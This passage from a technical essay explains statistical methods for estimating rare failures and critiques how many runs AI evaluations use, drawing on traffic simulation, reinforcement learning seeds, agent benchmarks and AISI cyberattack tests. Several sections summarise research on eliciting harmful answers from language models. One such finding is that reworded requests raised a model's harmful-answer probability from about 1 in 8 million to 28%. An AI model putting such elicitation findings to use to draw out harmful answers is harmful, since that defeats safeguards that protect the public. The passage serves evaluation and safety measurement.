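Small changes in *ξ* can greatly change the estimated probability. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 delays exceed 40 seconds, by 10 seconds on average, and that the developer wants to estimate the chance of a delay over 120 seconds, which no run reached. With *ξ* = 0, the chance is 0.1 × e^−8, or about 1 in 30,000. But an estimate of *ξ* from 100 values has a standard error of about 0.1. If the average excess stays at 10 seconds, *ξ* = 0.1 gives 1 in 5,800 and *ξ* = −0.1 gives 1 in 4.4 million. These two results, each one standard error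 from *ξ* = 0, differ by a factor of about 760.

The developer must also choose the threshold. If it is too high, few values remain to fit, and if it is too low, the fit mostly describes ordinary traffic. Suppose that 99% of runs have exponential delays with a mean of 10 seconds, and that in the other 1% a blocked junction raises the mean to 50. The true chance of a delay over 120 seconds is 1 in 1,100. With unlimited data and *ξ* set to 0, a threshold of 20 seconds gives an estimate of 1 in 32,000, and a threshold of 60 seconds gives 1 in 1,200. If the city required at most 1 in 10,000, the system would pass with the lower threshold and fail with the higher one. However, a developer with 1,000 runs would have only about five delays above the higher threshold. Letting *ξ* vary, and matching the mean and variance of the excesses, changes the lower threshold's estimate to about 1 in 1,500,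 but in a real test *ξ* would also be uncertain.

### Forecasting rare answers from language models

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory to predict how a language model will behave over far more queries than its developer can test. A model's answers are random, so each query has its own probability, *p*, of producing a harmful answer, which the paper calls the query's elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues convert *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). They assume that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores among the tested queries and extend it to higher scores.

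They tested the method on questions about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because computing it takes a single pass through the model instead of thousands of sampled answers. The tail fit's forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 50. A log-normal model fitted to all the tested queries was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 250. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the tail fit.

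The tail forecasts came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average ((1.7 − 0.72)/0.28). A developer can't tell whether a particular forecast is one of these misses, and the paper lists uncertainty estimates as future work.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a set level, such as 50%. Raising the number of tested queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the tail fit's error from 0.84 to 0.76 orders of magnitude. But the log-normal model fits a curve of the wrong shape, and its error rose from 3.3 to 4.0 with the extra data.

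All these forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same population as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. They extrapolate by at most about three orders of magnitude in their experiments, but expect the method to keep working at billions of queries, where nobody can check it.

### Importance sampling

Instead of extrapolating from ordinary runs, the developer can make the rare event more common in the simulator and correct for this afterwards. In *importance sampling*, the simulator draws each run *x* from an altered distribution *q*(*x*) in place of the real one, *p*(*x*). Each run counts with a weight equal to the ratio of the two probabilities:

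estimate = (1/*n*) × sum over the failed runs of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Suppose gridlock occurs only when a bridge closes, a signal fails and a football match ends at the same time. Each event has an independent probability of 1 in 100, so the probability of gridlock is one in a million. If the developer raises each event's probability to 1 in 2 in the simulation, about an eighth of the runs end in gridlock. Each gridlocked run is given a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million, to correct for the raised probabilities. Multiplying this weight by an eighth gives the true probability of one in a million. About 700 runs give a standard error of 10% of the estimate (from (1 − 1/8)/(*n*/8) = 0.1²), compared with 100 million for plain simulation.

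This works because the developer knew what causes gridlock. Suppose that an unsuspected software fault also freezes the signals in 1 run in 100,000. The true probability is then eleven times as high. The altered simulator does not make the fault more common, so 700 runs have only a 0.7% chance of containing it. The other 99.3% of tests give an estimate of about one in a million, with a standard error of about 10% and no sign that anything is missing. The estimate is still statistically unbiased, because large overestimates in the few tests that contain the fault balance the many underestimates. In those few tests, the run with the fault may have a weight of nearly 8, which pushes the estimate up to about 1%.

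Liu and colleagues showed a similar failure by changing the definition of the rare event after sampling. They asked a small story-writing model to continue a prompt, and tuned two importance-sampling methods to find highly toxic stories. Both methods estimated the probability of such stories to within 8% of a reference from about a million plain samples. When they reused the samples with a wider definition of toxicity, the estimates were 61% and 58% too low, because the methods had concentrated on stories that met the original definition. The reference for the wider definition is based on about 300 toxic stories, so chance can't explain the gap.

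Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sampled from a copy of a language model altered to give harmful answers more readily, then weighted the results to estimate how often the original model would give such answers. On 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 of these samples generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 samples of the original model. Overall, the paper reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Many samples are needed because a model whose most likely answer is safe can still give harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 10,000 samples per request included at least one harmful answer for 74% of them.

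The comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 plain samples produced no harmful answer, since there was nothing to compare with. But these are the requests where a shortcut would save the most samples, and the paper still reports probabilities as low as 5 in a trillion. Even where a comparison is possible, the estimate from plain sampling can be imprecise. For example, ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with true rates from 0.05% to 0.18%.

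A precise estimate for one request may also be a poor guide to others. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% for the worst rewording. Importance sampling here replaces only the seeds, so it has the same problem as running many seeds on few scenarios.

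They then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst probability among the other 70%, and the predictions were fairly accurate. But the description suggests that they randomly split the 7,725 rewordings rather than the 309 original requests. If so, nearly every request had rewordings in both groups, so the result does not show how well the method predicts the response to a new kind of request.

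### Accelerated tests of automated vehicles

The simulated laps of the Michigan test site used the same idea to make dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. The car in that test crashed roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A car that drives as well as a human would crash only about three times per million miles, and plain simulation would need about a million crash-free miles to show with 95% confidence that its crash rate is no higher than that. Safer cars would need even more miles, so testing them depends more on making dangerous manoeuvres frequent.

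In traffic simulations, the weights multiply from one moment to the next, which can ruin the estimate. Suppose another driver cuts in with a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each of ten moments, and the simulator raises this to 1 in 2. A run in which nobody cuts in has a weight of (0.999/0.5)^10, or about 1,000, and a single cut-in reduces this by a factor of 999. A few runs with very large weights can dominate the result. The simulator should therefore change the probabilities only at the moments that matter, which a person or a model has to identify.

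This selection can miss a fault. Few people would have listed the roundabout encounter that left the Michigan car stuck as a dangerous manoeuvre. The test found it because random traffic happened to produce it often enough. Extra cut-ins would not help find a fault that is just as unexpected but much rarer.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

Gridlock usually builds up. A queue forms at one junction, reaches the next and then blocks the crossing traffic. *Splitting* uses this by writing the small probability as a product of larger ones:

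P(gridlock) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(gridlock, given the last level)

The developer starts many runs, saves the state of those that reach level 1, and makes several copies of each. The copies continue with new random numbers, and the developer repeats this at every level. With six steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, the probability of completing all six is one in a million. With 5,400 runs per step, the relative variance is 6 × (0.9/0.1)/5,400 = 0.01, so 32,400 partial runs give a relative standard error of 10%. In practice the error is larger, because copies of the same run share a history.

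The levels have to be stages the system passes through before it fails. If a power cut can cause gridlock without any queue beforehand, runs with long queues are no closer to gridlock than other runs, so copying them doesn't help.

Liu and colleagues apply a version called weighted ensemble to language models. The model writes many answers in parallel. At set points, the method groups the unfinished answers, copies some in groups that have few, removes some from groups that have many, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but a poor grouping makes it vary widely between runs.

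In one experiment with the story-writing model, plain sampling gave a probability of about 1.24 in 100,000 for toxic stories. With 14,336 samples per attempt, the best-performing version of weighted ensemble averaged 1.29 in 100,000, but the standard deviation across attempts was 2.0 in 100,000, so a single attempt was unreliable. By the paper's measure, this version was about 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling, while a version that grouped stories by how toxic they already were was only 0.38 times as efficient. The two importance-sampling methods were also less efficient than plain sampling, at about 0.5 and 0.6 times (computed from their reported spreads using the same measure). However, they returned an estimate of zero in only about one attempt in eight or nine, whereas plain sampling with the same budget would do so 84% of the time.

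The reference value is based on only 13 toxic stories among 1,048,576, which gives it a standard error of 28%. The paper's relative errors of 1% for one version and 4% for another therefore can't show which is more accurate. The paper also states 40 seeds, but it reports estimates of zero in 2.9%, 5.9%, 8.8% and 91.2% of attempts for different versions of weighted ensemble, which correspond to 1, 2, 3 and 31 out of 34. An evaluator would want to know what happened to the other six attempts.

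A method built to find rare failures can also miss more common ones. For one category of harmful requests, 0.25% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were harmful, but one of the importance-sampling methods estimated this rate as zero for all five seeds. A plain sample of the same size, 1,024 answers, would have contained at least one harmful answer 92% of the time.

### Tests against known probabilities

The most demanding comparison so far, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), uses language models small enough for researchers to find the true probabilities. Wu and Hilton tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random text. They ran 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find how often each possible next token (a word or part of one) was the model's top choice. They then chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1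 in a billion and gave each estimation method 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

Two importance-sampling methods, which search for inputs that make the token more likely, beat two methods that fit distributions to the model's internal values. A simple bell-curve fit did barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. But before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer with a real system doesn't have. They did this partly because their scoring rule can't handle an estimate of zero.

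*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a scoring rule that accepts zeros. Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they had found no input that produces them. Wu and Hilton's better distribution method divides each internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It never returned zero, but it overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens, probably because it treats the two parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu's own splitting method was closest to the truth on balance, but its estimates varied more. They traced some of its worst underestimates to the distribution they had assumed for the internal states.

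The better method depended on the scoring. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did better on two of the three models and roughly tied on the other. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method did better because it tended to err by overestimating. Penalizing underestimates more heavily seems more sensible for a safety claim, though a method that overestimates heavily will also reject good systems.

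Wu and Hilton point out that an assumption sometimes makes it possible to estimate the probability of an event too rare to find by searching. For example, it is practically impossible to find an input that gives a particular output of a cryptographic hash function, but we can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. This estimate is good because there are strong reasons to believe the assumption, but few assumptions about a traffic simulator are as well supported.

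### Spreading the runs evenly

A developer can also try to learn more from each run by spreading the scenarios evenly. *Stratified sampling* divides the population into equally likely parts, such as 59 levels of traffic, and draws one run from each. *Latin hypercube sampling* does this for every input at once. With 59 runs, it divides each input's range into 59 equally likely slices, uses each slice once, and pairs the slices of different inputs at random.

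When each run uses a different slice of traffic, the runs are no longer independent, so the chance of 59 clean runs is no longer *q*^59. Suppose a controller exceeds the limit only in the heaviest 2% of traffic. The heaviest slice covers the top 1.7%, so one run always lands in the bad range, and this compliant controller fails every time. With independent runs, it would pass the 59-run test 30% of the time.

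That error favours the city, because stratified sampling with one independent draw from each of 59 equally likely parts never raises the consumer's risk of the clean-run plan. The chance of passing is the product of the 59 parts' compliance rates, and for a given average rate, that product is greatest when the rates are all equal.

Latin hypercube sampling has no such guarantee. Suppose a controller exceeds the limit whenever the ambulance is heading for the half of the city that is congested, north or south. This happens in half of all cases, so two independent runs are both clean a quarter of the time. A Latin hypercube of two runs puts one emergency in the north and one in the south, and congestion in the north in one run and in the south in the other. The ambulance therefore heads into congestion in both runs or in neither, and the controller passes half the time. The effect fades in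 larger tests, but a developer who uses Latin hypercube sampling cannot quote 0.95^59 as the risk of passing an unsafe controller.

The Sobol sequence that Larocca and colleagues prefer for their rocket model is, as they note, deterministic. A given system therefore always passes or always fails, depending on whether its failures lie between the points, so a confidence level has no meaning. Anyone can also work out the points in advance and tune a system to them. Larocca and colleagues chose the sequence because it brought the average to within 0.1% of its nominal value with fewer runs than random or Latin hypercube sampling, and it is a sensible choice for averages. For a percentile claim, the developer could shift the whole set of points at random, repeat this several times, and treat each repetition as one observation.

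### What to ask of a shortcut

Every shortcut gives the developer something new to choose. With the exponential delays described earlier, the 99th percentile is 49.9 seconds under a bell curve and 69 under an exponential curve, so a developer who tries both can report the one that passes. The developer can do the same with thresholds in a tail fit, levels in splitting and altered distributions in importance sampling. These choices need no extra runs, so a register of test attempts won't reveal them. The developer should therefore fix the method and all its settings in the test plan, using pilot runs that don't count towards the result. Where several distributions or thresholds are defensible, the plan should name them all and require the system to pass under the least favourable.

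The evaluator should also ask for a comparison with plain runs at the most extreme level plain runs can reach. Agreement at the 90th percentile proves little, as the bell curve example showed. With 10,000 plain runs, a delay that occurs once in 100 runs appears about 100 times, enough to check the method to within about 10%. A reference based on 13 events has too few to distinguish a good method from a mediocre one.

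The developer should repeat the whole procedure with fresh seeds and report every result, including the zeros. The spread between repetitions shows how much the method's estimates vary, which may not be clear from the standard error of a single attempt. An estimate of zero means only that the method found nothing. A large effective sample size is not enough to show that an estimate is reliable. In the story experiment, the weighted-ensemble version that grouped stories at random had by far the highest reported effective sample size, 4,085, but returned zero in 91% of attempts.

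In importance sampling, some of the runs should come from the unaltered simulator. Angell and colleagues mix the original model into the altered one so that every answer the original can give remains possible. If half the runs are unaltered, no weight can exceed 2, so an unexpected failure can't throw the estimate off as badly. In the gridlock example, the developer would then need about 1,500 runs instead of 700.

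Repeating the method won't reveal a cause of failure that it is unlikely to sample, and neither will a good fit. Only plain runs can put an upper bound on the probability of failures nobody thought of, and that takes as many runs as usual. After 10,000 plain runs without an exceedance, the total exceedance probability is below about 1 in 3,300, with 95% confidence. If the developer claims one in a million, the remaining factor of 300 depends on the assumption, and the evaluator should ask for reasons other than the runs to believe it.

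## How many runs do evaluations of AI systems use?

Evaluations of AI systems rarely use close to 10,000 plain runs. Researchers commonly repeat an experiment three to ten times, and many test a language model only once on each task. The table shows what such run counts imply about the tail. After *n* independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which the rule of three approximates when *n* is large. The other columns come from the binomial formula.

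| Independent runs | Upper bound after no failures | Upper bound after one failure | Confidence that at least 95% of runs succeed, after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% | 14% |
| 5 | 45% | 66% | 23% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 40% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | over 99.99% |

Ten clean runs are therefore compatible with a system that fails every fourth time.

Whether a claim is about one trained system or the training process depends on what changes from run to run. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and each training seed produces a different trained system. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling simulated power systems, uses five seeds per task and 10 to 50 test episodes per seed. If one trained system completed 50 independent episodes without a failure, its failure probability would be below 5.8%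 with 95% confidence. But if all five training runs produced good systems, the same confidence level would still allow up to 45% of future training runs to produce bad ones.

Researchers sometimes report only the uncertainty that comes from variation between test episodes. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) trains with eight seeds and tests each resulting system in 100 episodes. The paper acknowledges that its intervals cover the variation between episodes but not between seeds.

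### Seeds in reinforcement learning

Researchers have known for years that results from a few random seeds can mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained the same method ten times, split the results into two groups of five, and found a statistically significant difference between the groups. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared an algorithm with itself, using five seeds for each side, and also found a significant difference. A significance test should make this mistake 5% of the time, but with five seeds one common test made it about 10% of the time.

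Colas and colleagues recommend a pilot study to estimate how many seeds a comparison needs, but a small pilot can underestimate that number. In one of their examples, a five-seed pilot could understate the variation so much that it pointed to seven seeds when the comparison needed 17. They advise using at least 20 seeds in the pilot.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that reinforcement learning evaluations usually used three to ten runs. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games, they estimated that reliable median scores needed about 50 to 100. Few researchers could do that many, because on the larger set of more than 50 games, even five runs per game took over 1,000 days of computing on a graphics processor.

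Recent studies still often use few seeds. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to design learning algorithms, evaluates many of them with three seeds. On one task, a run either reaches the goal and scores about −130 or fails and scores −200. One algorithm averaged −178.6 with three seeds, two of which failed, but −144.9 with ten seeds, two of which failed. If a fifth of runs fail, a three-seed test is about five times as likely to miss the failures entirely (51%, or 0.8^3) as to include two or more (about 10%).

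The interval reported beside an average may not show that there were too few runs. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compared results from three seeds with results from 20. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds because those runs happened to give similar results, and results from the next 17 differed from them.

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 tasks. About two thirds of the resulting distributions differed significantly from a bell curve. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of one algorithm's runs failed, but the usual summary, the average plus or minus one standard deviation, did not include them. They recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile instead.

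That range describes the variation well, but it includes no margin for an unlucky sample. The 5th percentile of 100 scores is close to the fifth-lowest. To claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of training runs do better than some score, a researcher would have to use the second-lowest of those scores. Tanaka and Mahmood discuss tolerance intervals, which add such a margin, but find them needlessly complicated for describing variation.

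Most guidance on seed counts concerns the difference between two averages. The standard formula for the number of seeds per method is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *Δ*²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation between seeds and *Δ* is the true difference. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, measures a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. According to the guide, almost nobody runs a hundred seeds.

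Pass-or-fail results can need even more runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares networks with and without memory, and calculates that detecting a 10-point difference in how often they learn a task would take 93 seeds, and a 5-point difference 369. For one of the networks, the study could not have estimated the success rate on new maps to within 5 points with any number of seeds, because it had only 64 test maps.

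Different seeds can produce the same scenario. In *RLiD* (2026), 65,535 training seeds generated only 21,495 distinct starting boards for a puzzle. Of the 124 distinct boards in the benchmark, 104 also occurred in the training pool, so a good score may partly reflect the system's practice on those boards.

### Repeated attempts by language model agents

An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, such as by searching files and running code. Researchers usually let an agent attempt each task once and report the share it solves. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much that share varies when the same agent repeats the same tasks. They ran 12 combinations of model, software and settings ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed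 by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a company reports a 2-point improvement from one run of each model, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Setting it to zero should make repeated runs identical, but rounding in the hardware and other technical effects still cause differences. In one case, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens, then worded the next step slightly differently, and only one of them solved the task.

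The typical standard deviation between these runs was 1.5 points. By the same formula as for seeds, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points is not a universal constant and advises developers to measure their own.

Repeating the same tasks also doesn't reduce the uncertainty from which tasks were chosen for the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers, and repeats reduce only the second. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 63.5% of the 500 tasks. If these tasks were a random sample of programming work, a single run would have a standard error of 2.15 points. The standard deviation between the agent's repeated runs was 1.1 points,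 so unlimited repeats would only reduce the standard error to about 1.85 points (√(2.15² − 1.1²)), and adding tasks would help more.

### Success in every attempt

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or unpredictably on all of them. So researchers also report two other measures, each averaged over the tasks: *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k*, the probability that all *k* do. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

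If every task had been equally hard for this agent, its pass^5 would have been 0.5% (0.344^5). The agent must therefore solve some tasks quite reliably and others almost never. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another programming benchmark, uses three attempts per task. Its scores fall by a factor of two to three when all three attempts must succeed instead of at least one.

For an agent that has to work every time, pass^k is the more relevant measure, but it provides little evidence about a single task when *k* is small. An agent that succeeds in 80% of its attempts at a task has a 33% chance of succeeding in all of five attempts. Five successes out of five show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 55%. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses 52 identical runs for each pairing it compares on a single coding task. If all 52 had met some pass-or-fail criterion, they would show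 with 95% confidence that the failure probability was below 5.6%, but only for that task.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. It found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, and that even recent models often succeeded at a task in one run and failed in the next.

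Their measure of consistency is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over the tasks, where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. It is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With few attempts, this measure makes agents look more consistent than they are. With five attempts per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time scores 0.2 on average, because its observed share of successes differs from one half by chance, and the formula counts any difference as consistency. With one attempt per task, every agent scores 1.

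Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. Their customer service test has too few runs to detect such an agent reliably. If all 130 runs were independent, the agent would have a 27% chance (0.99^130) of completing them without causing catastrophic harm. The chance could be higher because the runs repeat 26 tasks.

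### Where the normal approximation fails

For a share of successes *s* in *n* questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends a 95% interval of

*s* ± 1.96 × √(*s* × (1 − *s*) / *n*)

This method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept the method for tests with thousands of questions but not for the small, specialised tests that have become common. They simulated tests with a known true success rate. With 100 questions, the method's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

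The normal interval is least accurate when failures are rare, which is the usual case in a safety test. If an agent completes 20 runs without a failure, the normal interval is 0% plus or minus 0, while the exact binomial interval is 0% to 16.8%. With one failure in 100 runs, the normal interval is −1.0% to 3.0%, while the exact one extends to 5.4%. A developer who used the normal interval could therefore claim a failure rate below 3% when the data don't rule out 5%.

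Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all success rates as equally likely. They consider the exact interval too wide because it contains the true rate more often than its stated confidence level. But they judge the methods by how often the intervals contain the true rate, averaged over many possible success rates, and a certificate needs a guarantee that holds for a system just over the limit. With a one-sided Wilson bound at 95% confidence, 52 clean runs would support a claim that the failure rate is at most 5%. A system at that limit completes 52 clean runs 6.9% of the time (0.95^52), which exceeds the 5% target for consumer's risk. The exact calculation requires 59 clean runs.

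### Ten attempts at a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated corporate network that a human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to take over. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model completed the test in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and no earlier model had completed it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

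The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 7% to 65% with 3 successes in 10 attempts, and 26% to 88% with 6 in 10. The improvement from three to six could easily be luck. If both versions were equally capable and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the newer version would get at least six of them 18% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 attempts with each version. There is other evidence of improvement, though, because the newer version also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

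Ten attempts are enough to show that the model can complete the test, since that takes only one success. Three successes in ten also show with 95% confidence that the success rate is above 8.7%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, so a defender has reason to worry even without knowing the rate precisely.

If ten attempts had all failed, the success rate could still have been as high as 26%. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. A small test can therefore show that a dangerous capability exists, but showing that it is rare takes a much larger test.

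All ten attempts also used the same network, like ten seeds for one scenario, and AISI had only two such networks. Neither network had active defenders, so the results don't show how the model would do against a well-defended company. On the other hand, each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that a higher limit would produce more successes.

AISI also has a separate set of shorter tasks. Only six of these would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. If those six were a random sample of such long tasks, the model could still fail on up to 39% of long tasks, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/6)). AISI says that a larger sample of long tasks could change its estimates, and that no single benchmark result precisely measures what a model can do.

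### Why evaluators run small tests

Many evaluators use few runs because more would cost too much. If each of 59 attempts at AISI's network used the full 100 million tokens, testing one model would take 5.9 billion tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.6 billion tokens for 60,000 attempts, an average of about 430,000 tokens per attempt. Good test questions can also be expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimate that a set of 510 contracts, labelled by law students and lawyers, cost $2 million.

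Extra runs also improve the estimate of an average less and less. In *CRAX*, the average interval narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and on most tasks further seeds added little. Very few runs may be enough to detect a large difference; Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that one run per agent can detect a 10-point improvement at the variation they measured. Neither argument justifies using so few runs for a tail claim, because five runs without a failure leave an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate, however consistent their results are.

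Evaluators can learn more from a few runs by making the conditions harsher than in normal use. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 20% to see how agents coped. Suppose an agent uses one tool per task and makes a dangerous mistake only when the tool fails, which happens 1% of the time in service. The agent will then make the mistake a twentieth as often in service as in the test, so ten runs without a mistake reduce the upper bound on its mistake rate in service from 26% to 1.3%. But this holds only if nothing else causes the mistake and, as with importance sampling, the harsher test can miss a fault unrelated to the tools.

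A developer may also have evidence from outside the test. People usually review a coding assistant's work before it takes effect, and Rabanser and colleagues argue that this is why such assistants have become popular despite their errors. If reviewers catch nine in ten of an agent's mistakes, a 26% upper bound on its mistake rate becomes a 2.6% bound on the rate of mistakes that get through. The developer has to measure the reviewers' catch rate to make this calculation, which doesn't apply to an agent that acts without review.

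Small tests suit some purposes that don't require certifying that failures are rare. A developer looking for faults to fix needs only ten runs for a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of seeing a fault that affects 10% of runs, and can look for the next one after repairing it. AISI uses its tests to tell governments how quickly capabilities are growing, and a rough estimate today may be more useful for that than a precise one next year.

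### Minimum results for deployment

The number of runs matters much more when a test decides whether an agent may go into service. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes repeated runs for financial agents, with extra runs where results vary or mistakes are costly. It also tells testers to set minimum acceptable results before they start. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real work.

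A minimum result means little without a number of runs and a confidence level. For example, a bank might require its agent to follow the rules in 95% of cases and accept 19 out of 20 test runs as proof. Its consumer's risk would be 74%, the same as for the city's 20-run plan, which allows one exceedance.
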